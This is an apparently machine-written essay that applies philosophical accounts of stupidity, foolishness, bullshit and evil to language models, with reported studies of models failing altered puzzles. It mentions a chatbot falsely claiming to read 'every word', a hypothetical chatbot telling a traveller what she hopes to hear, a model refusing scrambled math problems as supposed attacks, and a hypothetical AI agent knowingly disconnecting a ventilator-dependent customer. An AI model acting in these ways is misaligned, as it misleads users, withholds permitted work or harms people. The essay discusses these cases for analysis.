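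### Respecting the truth

Mulligan (2016), in *Foolishness and the value of knowledge*, uses "stupidity" for the opposite of intelligence. We may call people stupid in this sense if they can't do sums in their heads, stumble in their native language or miss an opportunity. Mulligan thinks that foolishness is a vice but stupidity is not. Engel (2016), in *The Epistemology of Stupidity*, similarly treats stupidity proper as a defect of competence or judgement, and foolishness as indifference to truth and the other aims of inquiry. He adds that the border between them is often blurred. Stupidity in Mulligan's sense is therefore close to what Golob calls dumbness, while Engel and Mulligan identify Musil's higher stupidity with foolishness.

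In an earlier paper, *L'avenir du crétinisme* (2014), Engel quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche as saying that the stupid person and the wit are both closed to the truth, but the stupid person respects it while the wit despises it. Engel's modern examples of wits are the theorists whom Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont attacked in the 1990s for misusing physics and mathematics. He describes them as learned, subtle and inventive, but faults them for caring more about saying something new or striking than something true.

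Mulligan's kind of stupidity is the easiest to find in a language model, because it requires only poor performance, not beliefs or wishes. By this measure, the models that failed most of the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* were stupid at those puzzles. But nobody would call a pocket calculator stupid for failing all of them, so we seem to use the word only for things we expect to be able to do the task.

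Foolishness is harder to establish. Engel connects it with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to chatbots in "ChatGPT is bullshit". They object to the common term "hallucination" for false output because it suggests that the system tried to perceive the world and failed. They argue that developers design language models to produce text that resembles human writing, so the models are indifferent to truth even when their answers are correct. They call speech without concern for truth "soft bullshit". "Hard bullshit" also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, and they think it is less clear that ChatGPT can do this.

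ChatGPT's assurance to Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" is a good example. It would probably have given much the same answer if it had retrieved her essays, so the answer did not depend on whether it was true.

Critics can reply that training aims at more than sounding human. In post-training, developers make accurate answers more likely, and many current systems search the web or run a calculation before they answer, so what they write depends to some extent on the facts. But this doesn't show that they care about the facts, since a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature and a thermometer doesn't care about it. Training can also favor answers that merely sound right, if the people who rate the answers prefer them.

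A more serious problem is that "indifferent" has two meanings. Sokal's targets could have cared about the truth and, according to Engel, did not. A stone is indifferent only in the sense that it doesn't care about anything. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, so it is fairly easy to show that a language model produces it. But it doesn't follow that the model is foolish. Malebranche's wit can despise the truth only because he has some idea of what it is worth. If a model has no attitudes, its text may be bullshit even though the model is neither foolish nor wise.

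If models do have attitudes, some of their false statements may not be bullshit either. Suppose a traveller hopes her ticket is refundable, but the railway's website states that it isn't. If the network represents the ticket as non-refundable but the chatbot tells her what she wants to hear, its answer is closer to a lie. Researchers could test for indifference to the truth by separately varying the policy stated on the website and what the traveller hopes. A chatbot whose answer follows her hopes regardless of the stated policy is insensitive to the truth, even if it often tells her that accuracy matters.

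### The wrong concept for the job

In Golob's theory, a stupid agent lacks a good concept for the case in front of it, whereas the doctor in Kant's example has the right concepts but can't apply them to his case.

Golob's main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. Ian Hamilton, another British general, supposedly remarked that Haig thought of the front as "mobile operations at the halt". Haig had trained for cavalry warfare, and if Hamilton was right, Haig understood the trenches as a cavalry campaign that had stopped moving. Without claiming that this description is fair, Golob argues that if it is true, Haig was stupid, however intelligent he may have been, because his way of thinking about the war got in the way of winning it.

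Golob turns this into a definition. An individual or group is stupid relative to a goal and a concept if and only if two conditions hold:

1. By using the concept in pursuit of the goal, the agent hampers its own pursuit of that goal.
2. The agent uses the concept because it has no better one that could do the same explanatory work, or because it has a better one but only limited access to it.

The first condition makes stupidity depend on what the agent wants. Village elders who blame an illness on witchcraft are stupid if they want to cure it, but talk of witches may serve them well if they want to stop people questioning their leadership. Engel makes a similar point by retelling Daniel Dennett's story of a man whom villagers laugh at because, offered a five-cent nickel or a ten-cent dime, he always takes the nickel. He explains that they would stop offering if he took the dime.

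The second condition concerns the cause of the failure. Golob imagines a lazy Haig who had the concepts he needed but stuck to the old ones to have more free time. That would be negligence, and the army could solve it by appointing someone more energetic. But if every British officer learned to think in cavalry terms, a more energetic or cleverer general from the same background would do little better. Someone can also have the right concepts and never stop to use them. Hannah Arendt called this thoughtlessness when she wrote about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and she too distinguished it from stupidity.

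One awkward consequence is that Aristotle's physics may be stupid, because he lacked concepts he needed to explain why things fall. Golob suggests that Aristotle may have had different or more modest aims. Or he may have been stupid without being to blame, since nobody in his time could have developed modern physics. The second answer makes "stupid" a much milder word than in everyday speech.

### Five politicians

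Golob uses five imaginary politicians, who all publicly blame drug addicts, to show what his definition excludes. He assumes for the sake of argument that the best way to reduce the harm from addiction is the philosopher Hanna Pickard's policy of "responsibility without blame", which holds addicts responsible for their actions without condemning them.

| Politician | Main aim | Grasp of Pickard's idea | What leads to the blaming | Verdict |
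|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | Re-election | Full | He knows that blaming addicts wins votes | Cynical |
| Bob | Re-election | Full | His ambition has biased him, so he believes that blame works better | Biased |
| Chloe | Reducing harm | Full | Her religious convictions lead her to think about addiction in terms of shame | Acts as if stupid |
| Doug | Reducing harm | Weak | He can think in Pickard's terms only with conscious effort | Partly stupid |
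| Emma | Reducing harm | None | Her only concept of responsibility includes blame | Stupid |

All five say false things, and all except Abe believe them, so false beliefs are not enough to make someone stupid. Abe and Bob don't meet the first condition because blaming addicts helps them win elections. They don't meet the second either, since both understand Pickard's idea perfectly.

Chloe is the hardest case. Like Emma, she wants to reduce harm, defeats her own purpose, and never considers a better idea. Golob treats her differently because she could explain Pickard's policy fluently if anyone asked. This makes no difference to the addicts she harms, but it affects what would help her. Emma needs someone to teach her the idea and Doug needs practice in using it, while Chloe would need to reconsider her religious convictions.

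### Could a booking agent be stupid?

Suppose a strike stops all the trains and a booking agent treats it as a delay. It rebooks the traveller on the next train and then on the one after that, but neither runs. If the agent has the goal of getting her to the conference, using the concept of a delay hampers that goal.

Whether the agent is stupid then depends on why it uses this concept. If it has no concept of a strike, it is like Emma. If it can explain strikes when the traveller asks but rarely uses this knowledge while booking, it is like Doug. If it readily applies the concept of a strike elsewhere, but instructions from the railway company keep it from treating any disruption as one, it is like Chloe. And if its real goal is to collect a fee for each new booking, it is no more stupid than Abe.

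Emma's condition should be fairly rare in language models, since they learn from text about almost everything people have thought of. The exceptions include things that appeared after the training text was written. If a railway introduces a new kind of ticket, a model that doesn't look it up may describe it in terms of the old kinds. This would closely parallel Golob's opening example of stupidity, the saying that generals always fight the last war.

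Doug's condition seems much more common. A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash treats the question as one about short journeys. It can also treat it as one about getting a car to a place, which is better, but it often does so only when the instructions encourage it to. Wu and colleagues found the same gap between having common sense and using it. Under Golob's theory, this would be partial stupidity if the model has a goal that the mistake hampers.

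This condition is the main obstacle to calling a language model stupid. Golob takes no position on what it is to have a goal. An interpretationist would say that the booking agent wants to get the traveller to her conference if it keeps trying new routes until she arrives. But if only the traveller has this goal, the agent hampers only her, as a bad map would. Golob's definition also covers groups, so perhaps the traveller and her agent could be stupid together.

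### Is the stupidity in the training text?

For Engel, foolishness is a fault in a person's character. Golob thinks it is usually more helpful to look at the tradition from which people get their concepts. He compares his approach to public health, because a tradition full of bad concepts can affect anyone who trains in it. On this view, the right response to Haig's failure was to reform the training of officers.

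A language model seems to be an ideal case, because it learns its concepts from human-written text. Falk gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the words "She walked into the boardroom, wearing", and the model's continuation put the woman in a high school uniform and a fake ponytail and called her "the girl". Falk reports that it rarely described men this way. This picture of women presumably came from the training text, and another network trained on the same text might well reproduce it, just as another cavalry officer might have repeated Haig's mistakes.

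However, Haig learned one military tradition, whereas a language model learns from many that contradict each other. Golob mentions a German officer, Rohr, who already had a better way of thinking about the trenches. A model trained on military history will have learned from accounts of both men. Which way of thinking it uses depends on the request and on post-training, so the training text can't be the whole explanation.

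Some mistakes don't come from any tradition. Chatbots used to say that "strawberry" contains two Rs, which nobody teaches children. The usual explanation is that the software turns the word into tokens, so the network doesn't receive the separate letters. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) also discusses an AI answer that recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. A language model can explain what satire is, but the system didn't treat this article as satire.

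### Machines built to be wrong

François Rollin, a French comedian, has suggested that artificial stupidity should be easy to build, because the system only has to give answers unrelated to the questions. If asked how many stars there are in the universe, to the nearest 20 per cent, it might answer "8". *Some thoughts about artificial stupidity and artificial dumbness* (Lieber, Mailly and colleagues, 2023), which Rollin co-wrote, argues that this is at least partly wrong.

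They distinguish stupidity from nonsense. A stupid answer comes from reasoning that could have been appropriate but went wrong, while a nonsensical answer comes from a process that was irrelevant from the start. For example, the product of 12,345 and 67,890 is 838,102,050, and "Stéphanie de Monaco" would be a nonsensical answer. An answer of 838,102,051 is only 1 too high, but some people would call it stupid because multiplying a whole number by a number ending in 0 always gives a number ending in 0. An answer of 838,012,050 is 90,000 too low, but it will probably seem less stupid because it looks like an ordinary slip. How stupid an answer seems therefore depends on how easily the person could have avoided the mistake, not just on the size of the error.

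A system that is always wrong can also be informative. Lieber and colleagues imagine training a program to label photographs of naked mole rats as bicycles and photographs of bicycles as naked mole rats. If the training succeeds, anyone who reverses the program's answers will nearly always be right, because the program has learned to tell the two apart as well as an ordinary classifier has. This distinguishes it from a source of bullshit, whose answers are no guide to the truth even when reversed.

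For Lieber and colleagues, something is stupid only if it keeps making mistakes after its environment has given it good reason to stop. An occasional stupid answer isn't enough, since everyone gives one sometimes. Whether a language model meets this standard depends on whether "the model" means the network or the character in a particular conversation. If an assistant tells a user to walk to the car wash and the user points out that the car has to be there, the assistant may correct itself and not repeat the mistake in that conversation. But the network's weights haven't changed, so it may answer "walk" to the next user who asks. The network could therefore be stupid even if the character in the first conversation was not.

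### Trusting stupid machines and laughing at them

Falk thinks fear of superintelligent machines distracts people from the harm stupid ones can do. He finds this harm described in much older literature. In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, the knight Artegall has a servant, Talus, an iron man who thrashes lawbreakers and has no idea of mercy. Artegall leaves more and more of his work to Talus and stops using his own conscience. In *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift describes a professor who has written all the words of his language on blocks in a large frame. Forty pupils turn handles to rearrange the blocks and write down any phrases that appear, and the professor believes this will produce books on philosophy and law without study. E.T.A. Hoffmann's story "Der Sandmann" is about a student who falls in love with a clockwork woman, partly because she listens to him for hours and never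 disagrees.

Artegall is lazy, the professor is vain and the student wants an admirer, so each relies on a machine that suits his weakness, though none of these machines outwits anybody. Falk also describes stupid devices that help people to think, such as the map that Uncle Toby uses in Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy* to explain a siege to listeners who don't know the military terms. The map can't understand a siege, but it helps the listeners judge what happened.

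People who share ridiculous AI answers online are less likely to trust them. Sarkar argues that these answers are in one sense correct, because someone who asks a chatbot how many rocks to eat already knows not to eat any and wants something funny to share. A sensible answer would disappoint them. The joke depends on imagining a naive user who asks sincerely and believes the reply, although almost everyone who asks knows better.

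Sarkar rejects three common defences of such answers. The first is that they result from how models work, as when people say a model miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" because it processes text as tokens. The second is that the answer would be right in another context. For example, a chatbot that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 would be right if these were software versions. The third is that the answer came from a bad source, such as the article in *The Onion*. Sarkar thinks these defences only shift the fault to the user, who supposedly asked a meaningless question, had the wrong context in mind or searched the wrong material.

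Calling the answers correct means judging them by whether they give people what they want, rather than whether they are true. The advice to eat rocks is still false, and Sarkar accepts that less obvious mistakes can mislead people who want a true answer. But his argument is a good reason not to judge language models by the answers people share, since people pick those for being absurd. He also advises researchers not to use such examples to justify work on improving AI systems, which seems too strict if they go on to test the examples properly. The car-wash question could be shared as a joke, but Jo asked it repeatedly under different instructions and learned something about when the model gets it right.

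## Why does a model solve one problem and fail its near twin?

A user who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash should drive if he wants to wash his car, but walk if he only wants to buy a gift card. The two requests differ by only a few words. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company Opper AI put the washing question to 53 language models in February 2026, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

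Language models often solve a problem and then fail a version that differs in its wording, its setting or one small detail. They sometimes change their answer when the detail is irrelevant, and sometimes keep the same answer when the detail matters a great deal.

### The Monty Hall puzzle after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show host shows a contestant three closed boxes. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to box B.

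She should switch. Suppose she plays 300 times and always chooses A. The car will be in A about 100 times, and in those games she wins by staying. In the other 200, the host has to open the only remaining box with a goat, so the car is in the box he leaves closed and she wins by switching. Switching doubles her chance of winning the car, from 1/3 to 2/3.

In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem and it answered correctly. When he added that the doors were made of glass, ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, language models were getting the glass version right. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the models hadn't become better at reasoning. They think that either the models had learned from online discussions of Fraser's version or developers had corrected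 the answer by hand.

To test this, Collins and Thorne invented a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed. After the apocalypse, a few survivors agree to play the game with a car and two goats. A contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may change her choice. In late April 2025, they asked 20 language models whether she should, and all of them recommended switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse only to say that it made no difference.

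The researchers also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and then asked them the new question. Of the 14 replies, they excluded two that gave no explanation and two that got stuck disputing the original solution. The remaining ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car.

A contestant who wants a goat has a 2/3 chance of getting one if she stays with A and a 1/3 chance if she switches to B, the reverse of the odds for the car. One person noticed that she is certain to get a goat if the rules allow her to take box C. Two of the others considered what she wanted but wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to contain a goat. The models got the probabilities right but assumed that she wanted the car.

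This comparison is not clear-cut. The people had just heard the ordinary solution, which may have led them to expect a twist, and there were only ten answers. It is also debatable whether "switch" is wrong, because the survivors have agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", in which the car is the prize, and a reader could reasonably treat the apocalypse as irrelevant.

### Overshadowing

Collins and Thorne argue that new scientific ideas circulate first in conversation among small groups of experts, and that people write about them extensively only later. Because a model learns mainly from written text, it has little information to draw on when a question is new.

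But a model can also fail when people have written a great deal about a question, because the usual answer may become so dominant that the model gives it even when someone has changed the question. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing and take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may or may not lead to its death. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered "50%". He also adapted the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. His version had only a goat, and the boat had room for it, but GPT-4o still described a series of crossings.

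Collins and Thorne say that one could describe the models' answers to the apocalypse puzzle in the same way. However, one of their results is hard for their theory to explain. Collins gave ChatGPT a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably no one had written about this version. The model had apparently learned something more general from the glass doors, such as that a visible clue can reveal where the car is. Collins and Thorne admit that they find this puzzling.

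They also predict that models will start to solve the apocalypse version once people have read about it. But a model that had become better at reasoning would solve it too, so success wouldn't show which explanation was right. To find out, researchers would need to keep inventing new versions and testing models on them before publishing them.

### Defining a concept and using it

Models can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, and it could then tell that they didn't.

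Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work. A teacher can conclude from a few questions that a pupil understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line should have eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will expose the mistake.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines an interpretation *f* of a concept as a function that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but still differs from *f*\* on other questions. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing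 behind them.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. On average, the models failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example and 40 per cent when asked to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, which means they got just over a quarter of these questions wrong.

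A model might do this because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has several conflicting ones. To find out, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query to say which it was. On the same scale, disagreement between the two answers ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, which suggests that it has conflicting ideas of the concepts.

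These results show a gap between defining a concept and using it, but they don't show that only machines have this gap. Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and didn't give people the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Kant's example of a doctor who knows the rules of medicine but can't apply them to a patient suggests that people can have this problem too. The models in the study are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

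### How the models of 2026 do

Earlier tests of altered problems often used school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a popular set of word problems and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals were in their training data. Changing the names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o. But every leading model did worse, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. A question about how many apples someone picked might mention that five of them were small. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

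The best models of 2026 are much less affected by changes to a problem's form. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from a difficult school mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or mixing two problems together. In nearly every case they told the model how to recover the original. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B, a small model with public weights. But on one set of problems, Gemini scored only 65 per cent when the text wound up and down the columns of a grid, compared with 99 per cent when it wound back and forth along the rows.

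All these alterations leave the answer unchanged, so they can't show whether a model changes its answer when it should. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, a small edit removes a hidden condition and reverses the right choice. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Each model's score was how often it made the cautious choice when the condition required it, minus how often it made that choice when the condition was removed. A model that always made the cautious choice would score 0.

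| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have seemed perfect on an ordinary test, which includes only questions where the condition applies, but on the paired test it often allowed for a problem that wasn't there. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, although the human score is inflated because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which pairs to keep. Models also often failed a version of the car-wash problem. When the user needed new tyres fitted to a car and the shop was across the street, models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

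### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for these failures. Each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | How it accounts for "switch" in the apocalypse puzzle | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No competence | The model can't reason about the game at all | It will fail any problem that isn't close to its training text |
| Masked competence | The model could work out what a survivor wants, but something interferes | It will succeed once the interference is removed |
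| Familiar answer | The usual solution wins out over the details of this case | Its mistakes will match the answers to better-known problems |
| Misread question | The model takes the question to be about winning the car | It will answer differently if someone says that the contestant wants a goat |

The explanation that models have no competence is the hardest to defend for the best current systems. It is difficult to see how GPT-5.4 could recover a scrambled competition problem and solve it if it could only repeat familiar steps. Our experience with older machines may make us too quick to infer a lack of ability from a single mistake. Downes, in *AI and all that*, recalls giving his students cheap calculators for exams. If one got a sum wrong, it was broken and went in the bin. A language model can get one sum wrong and the next hundred right, so we can infer much less about its ability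 from a mistake.

The idea of masked competence comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know about their language from how well they use it when tired or distracted. In a simple example, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy in Golikov's test fell by 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled problems. The researchers suspect that its safety training led it to treat them as attacks, so its low score is weak evidence of poor mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues also found that models with public weights did worse on a problem when they had just solved several unrelated ones in the same text, which resembles distraction in people.

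Wu and colleagues also argue for masked competence. When they retested four models without the surrounding task, all four supplied the relevant common sense more than 90 per cent of the time. But they retested only cases where a model had noticed that the plan was impossible, which excluded many where it had shown no sign of noticing. They also found that models did better when told to check first whether a plan was feasible. However, every plan in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two versions of each problem. They tried three kinds of instruction, such as listing the necessary conditions first, on four models. In only one of the 12 combinations did the model become reliably better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was small.

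There is good evidence that familiar answers cause some of the failures. GPT-4o's "50%" is the right answer to Schrödinger's puzzle, whereas a merely confused model could have given any number. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts by models to solve interactive visual puzzles. In 66 per cent of them, the model assumed that the puzzle worked the way such puzzles usually do, although nothing on the screen supported this. The models questioned their mistaken belief at least once in 89.4 per cent of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5 per cent. In 36 of the failures, the model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it.

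Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven models with public weights preferred walking as the distance increased from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference weakened gradually, unlike what you'd expect from retrieving a stored answer, and it did so in much the same way whether the user wanted coffee or a car wash. Mentioning the car wash only shifted the preference somewhat towards driving at every distance. If the models had treated the car's presence as a requirement, the distance to the car wash wouldn't have mattered. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at 100 metres, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

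This explanation is compatible with masked competence, since a familiar answer may be what interferes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a similar failure on questions about other people's thoughts, where models had plenty of common sense but misunderstood the particular situation because they applied it too generally.

A misread question is the most charitable explanation of the apocalypse result, and it would be easy to test by adding that the contestant would rather have a goat. Misreading may also explain some of the failures in Wu's study. GLM-5.1 noticed that the plan was impossible but went along with it in 44 per cent of all cases, perhaps because it assumed the user wanted the calculation anyway. Some tests also mark sensible answers as wrong. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave three models short stories that psychologists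 use to test whether people understand lies, jokes and bluffs. The models were almost perfect, but they all considered and rejected the same double bluff in favour of another explanation that also made some sense.

Misreading is a less convincing explanation for the failures on the glass doors and dead cat problems. Someone who thought "dead" was a slip would normally say so before answering "50%".

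### People fail near twins too

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", although they know that Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It closely resembles the dead-cat example because a familiar question suggests an answer before the listener notices what has changed.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." They are less likely to accept "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects", which has the same faulty structure. Li and colleagues cite 2024 research in which Andrew Lampinen and co-authors found that an argument's content affects language models' reasoning in similar ways.

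People also respond to how a choice is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. Only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a fair comparison between models and people should take such flaws into account, since people also base their expectations on what has usually happened. Most people sometimes fail the near twin of a problem they can solve, so such a failure doesn't prove that a system can't reason.

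Models and people still tend to fail in different places. The raters in Li's study almost always chose correctly when a hidden condition applied. GPT-5.4 solves competition problems that defeat most adults, but it made the right choice only 47 per cent of the time when something had to be present at the destination. Few people have that combination of strengths and weaknesses. This matters because we judge people's abilities from a few samples. An examiner who has seen a student solve a hard problem can safely assume the student would take her car to the car wash, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues are right about this, even if people sometimes misuse concepts they can define.

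The evidence so far better supports the view that people and models differ in their pattern of errors than the view that they differ in kind. In both, a familiar cue can outweigh a relevant fact, and both often do better when someone points that fact out. The underlying processes could still be very different, and test scores can't settle whether they are.

### Was "switch" a stupid answer?

If stupidity is poor performance, as Mulligan thinks, "switch" was stupid only if it was wrong, and that depends on what the question meant. ChatGPT's answer about the glass doors is a clearer case. The model could solve the standard puzzle but didn't recognise that the standard solution no longer applied, which is what Kant meant by a lack of judgement.

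On Golob's theory, stupidity requires a goal and a concept that gets in its way. Suppose a model's goal is to help the contestant get what she needs. Treating her situation purely as a probability puzzle could hamper that goal, but whether the model is stupid depends on why it doesn't think about what survivors need. It very likely has a concept of this, given how much people have written about hunger and disaster. Researchers could check with a further prompt that doesn't supply the idea, such as "List everything that might matter to the contestant" rather than "Remember that survivors need food."

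Instructions that help a model solve a problem can fail inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question, using the four-step instructions that had worked well in Jo's study. With these instructions alone, the model correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials and always mentioned that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was never right in 20 trials. With a second longer prompt, it was right six times.

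The model must have had the idea that the car needs to be at the car wash, since it had produced it 100 times without anyone stating it. With the second longer prompt, 13 of the 20 answers didn't mention it. Those answers suggest poor access, like that of Golob's politician Doug, which would make the model partly stupid if it has a goal. The other seven answers did, but only two of them recommended driving. In the remaining five, the model stated the right concept but didn't use it. Golob doesn't count that as stupidity, so his verdict on the same model can change from one answer to the next.

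For the apocalypse puzzle, researchers could ask the same models what survivors should trade for, without mentioning boxes or game shows. If the models readily recommended goats but still advised the contestant to switch, they would be like Chloe, the politician who understands the better idea but whose convictions keep her from considering it. If they suggested goats only after a hint, they would be more like Doug.

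## What makes an act or an agent malicious or evil?

A stupid mistake can kill someone just as a malicious act can. Suppose an electricity company tells a clerk to disconnect customers who haven't paid. One of them owes £90 and, according to a note in his file, can't breathe without an electric ventilator. The clerk cuts off his supply and he dies. She may have done this because she failed to see what the note implied, or because she wanted him dead.

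Suppose an AI agent does the clerk's job. It reads the note, writes in its chain of thought that the customer will probably die, and disconnects him. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true of the agent for its act to be evil.

### Malice, cruelty and indifference

A malicious clerk disconnects the customer because she wants him harmed. She would be disappointed if a neighbour saved him with a generator. A callously indifferent clerk understands the note but doesn't care. She wants the account closed, so the rescue would make no difference to her.

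Cruelty is the deliberate infliction of suffering without justification. Hacker (2024), in *Badness, Wickedness, Evil and the Death of the Soul*, calls it the deadliest of the vices. A cruel person need not bear a grudge. In one of Hacker's examples, someone pours petrol over an animal and sets it alight for amusement. Hacker thinks fear, stupidity, thoughtlessness and indifference can all lead to cruelty, so a cruel act doesn't show which of them caused it.

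English law uses "malice" more broadly. In 1957 the Court of Criminal Appeal heard the appeal of a man named Cunningham, who had torn a gas meter off a wall to steal the money inside. Gas leaked into the house next door and partly asphyxiated a woman. The court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that "maliciously" meant "wickedly". It held that Cunningham acted maliciously only if he intended that kind of harm or was reckless, meaning that he foresaw the harm and took the risk anyway. The indifferent clerk could therefore be malicious in the legal sense even though she wishes the customer no ill.

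"Evil" has a broad sense and a narrow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) explains that toothaches, hurricanes and harmless lies are all evils in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, people use the word to condemn only the worst acts and characters, and only moral agents can be evil. Malicious acts are often too minor to be evil in this sense. The philosopher Luke Russell gives the example of mildly insulting a bus driver out of malice, which nobody would call evil.

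### Harm without a special motive

Claudia Card based her theory on atrocities, including the Holocaust, the Rwandan genocide and the Tuskegee syphilis experiments, in which American government doctors left hundreds of Black men untreated to study the disease. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she chose atrocities because nobody seriously disputes that they are evil and because their scale makes the main features of evil easier to see. In her 2002 definition, an evil is a harm that meets three conditions:

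1. Someone could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. Someone culpably inflicted, tolerated, aggravated or maintained it.
3. It deprives others, or seriously risks depriving them, of what they need for a tolerable life or a decent death.

Card left out motives because she wanted to focus on relieving victims' suffering rather than understanding perpetrators. The Tuskegee experiments support her approach. Some of the doctors may have wanted only to advance medicine, but that doesn't seem to make what they did any less evil.

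Paul Formosa raises a difficulty for Card's definition of evil in *A Conception of Evil* (2008). Dave, who hardly ever drinks, hears that his closest friend has died, gets very drunk and drives home. Another car swerves to avoid him and hits a tree, killing a family of five. The next day he is overcome with guilt. The deaths were foreseeable and Dave was to blame, so Card's definition seems to make this an evil. Formosa expects many people to find it very wrong but not evil. Card could accept that it is an evil, since Dave's remorse does not lessen the harm to the family. But "evil" would then no longer single out the people who deserve our harshest condemnation.

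The agent that disconnected the customer easily meets two of Card's conditions for evil, because the harm was fatal and the agent predicted it in writing. Card also requires the agent to be culpable, but not to have feelings or to aim to harm anyone.

Russell doesn't require a special motive either. He thinks an evil act is an extremely wrong one with a suitable connection to serious harm. This account handles failed attempts well, since a man who tries to blow up a roomful of people seems to do something evil even if the police stop him.

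Russell's account depends heavily on what makes acts wrong. Formosa, in *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, imagines a choice between taking down a social media site for a while, which deprives a billion people of one unit of happiness each, and torturing one person, which deprives that person of a million units. If an act's wrongness were simply the unhappiness it caused, taking down the site would be a thousand times worse than the torture. Russell can reject that theory of wrongness, but he then needs one that explains why torture is so much worse.

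### Pleasure and blindness to reasons

Other philosophers think evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing, and they look for the difference in the wrongdoer's mind. Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as wrong acts that please the person who does them. A torturer who enjoys his work is the obvious case in his favour. But enjoying a white lie doesn't make it evil, and a serial killer's torture of his victims is surely evil even if he feels nothing while doing it.

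The agent would do evil in Steiner's sense only if it enjoyed disconnecting the customer. Its training text contains many sentences like "I enjoyed that", so writing one would be weak evidence that the agent felt anything.

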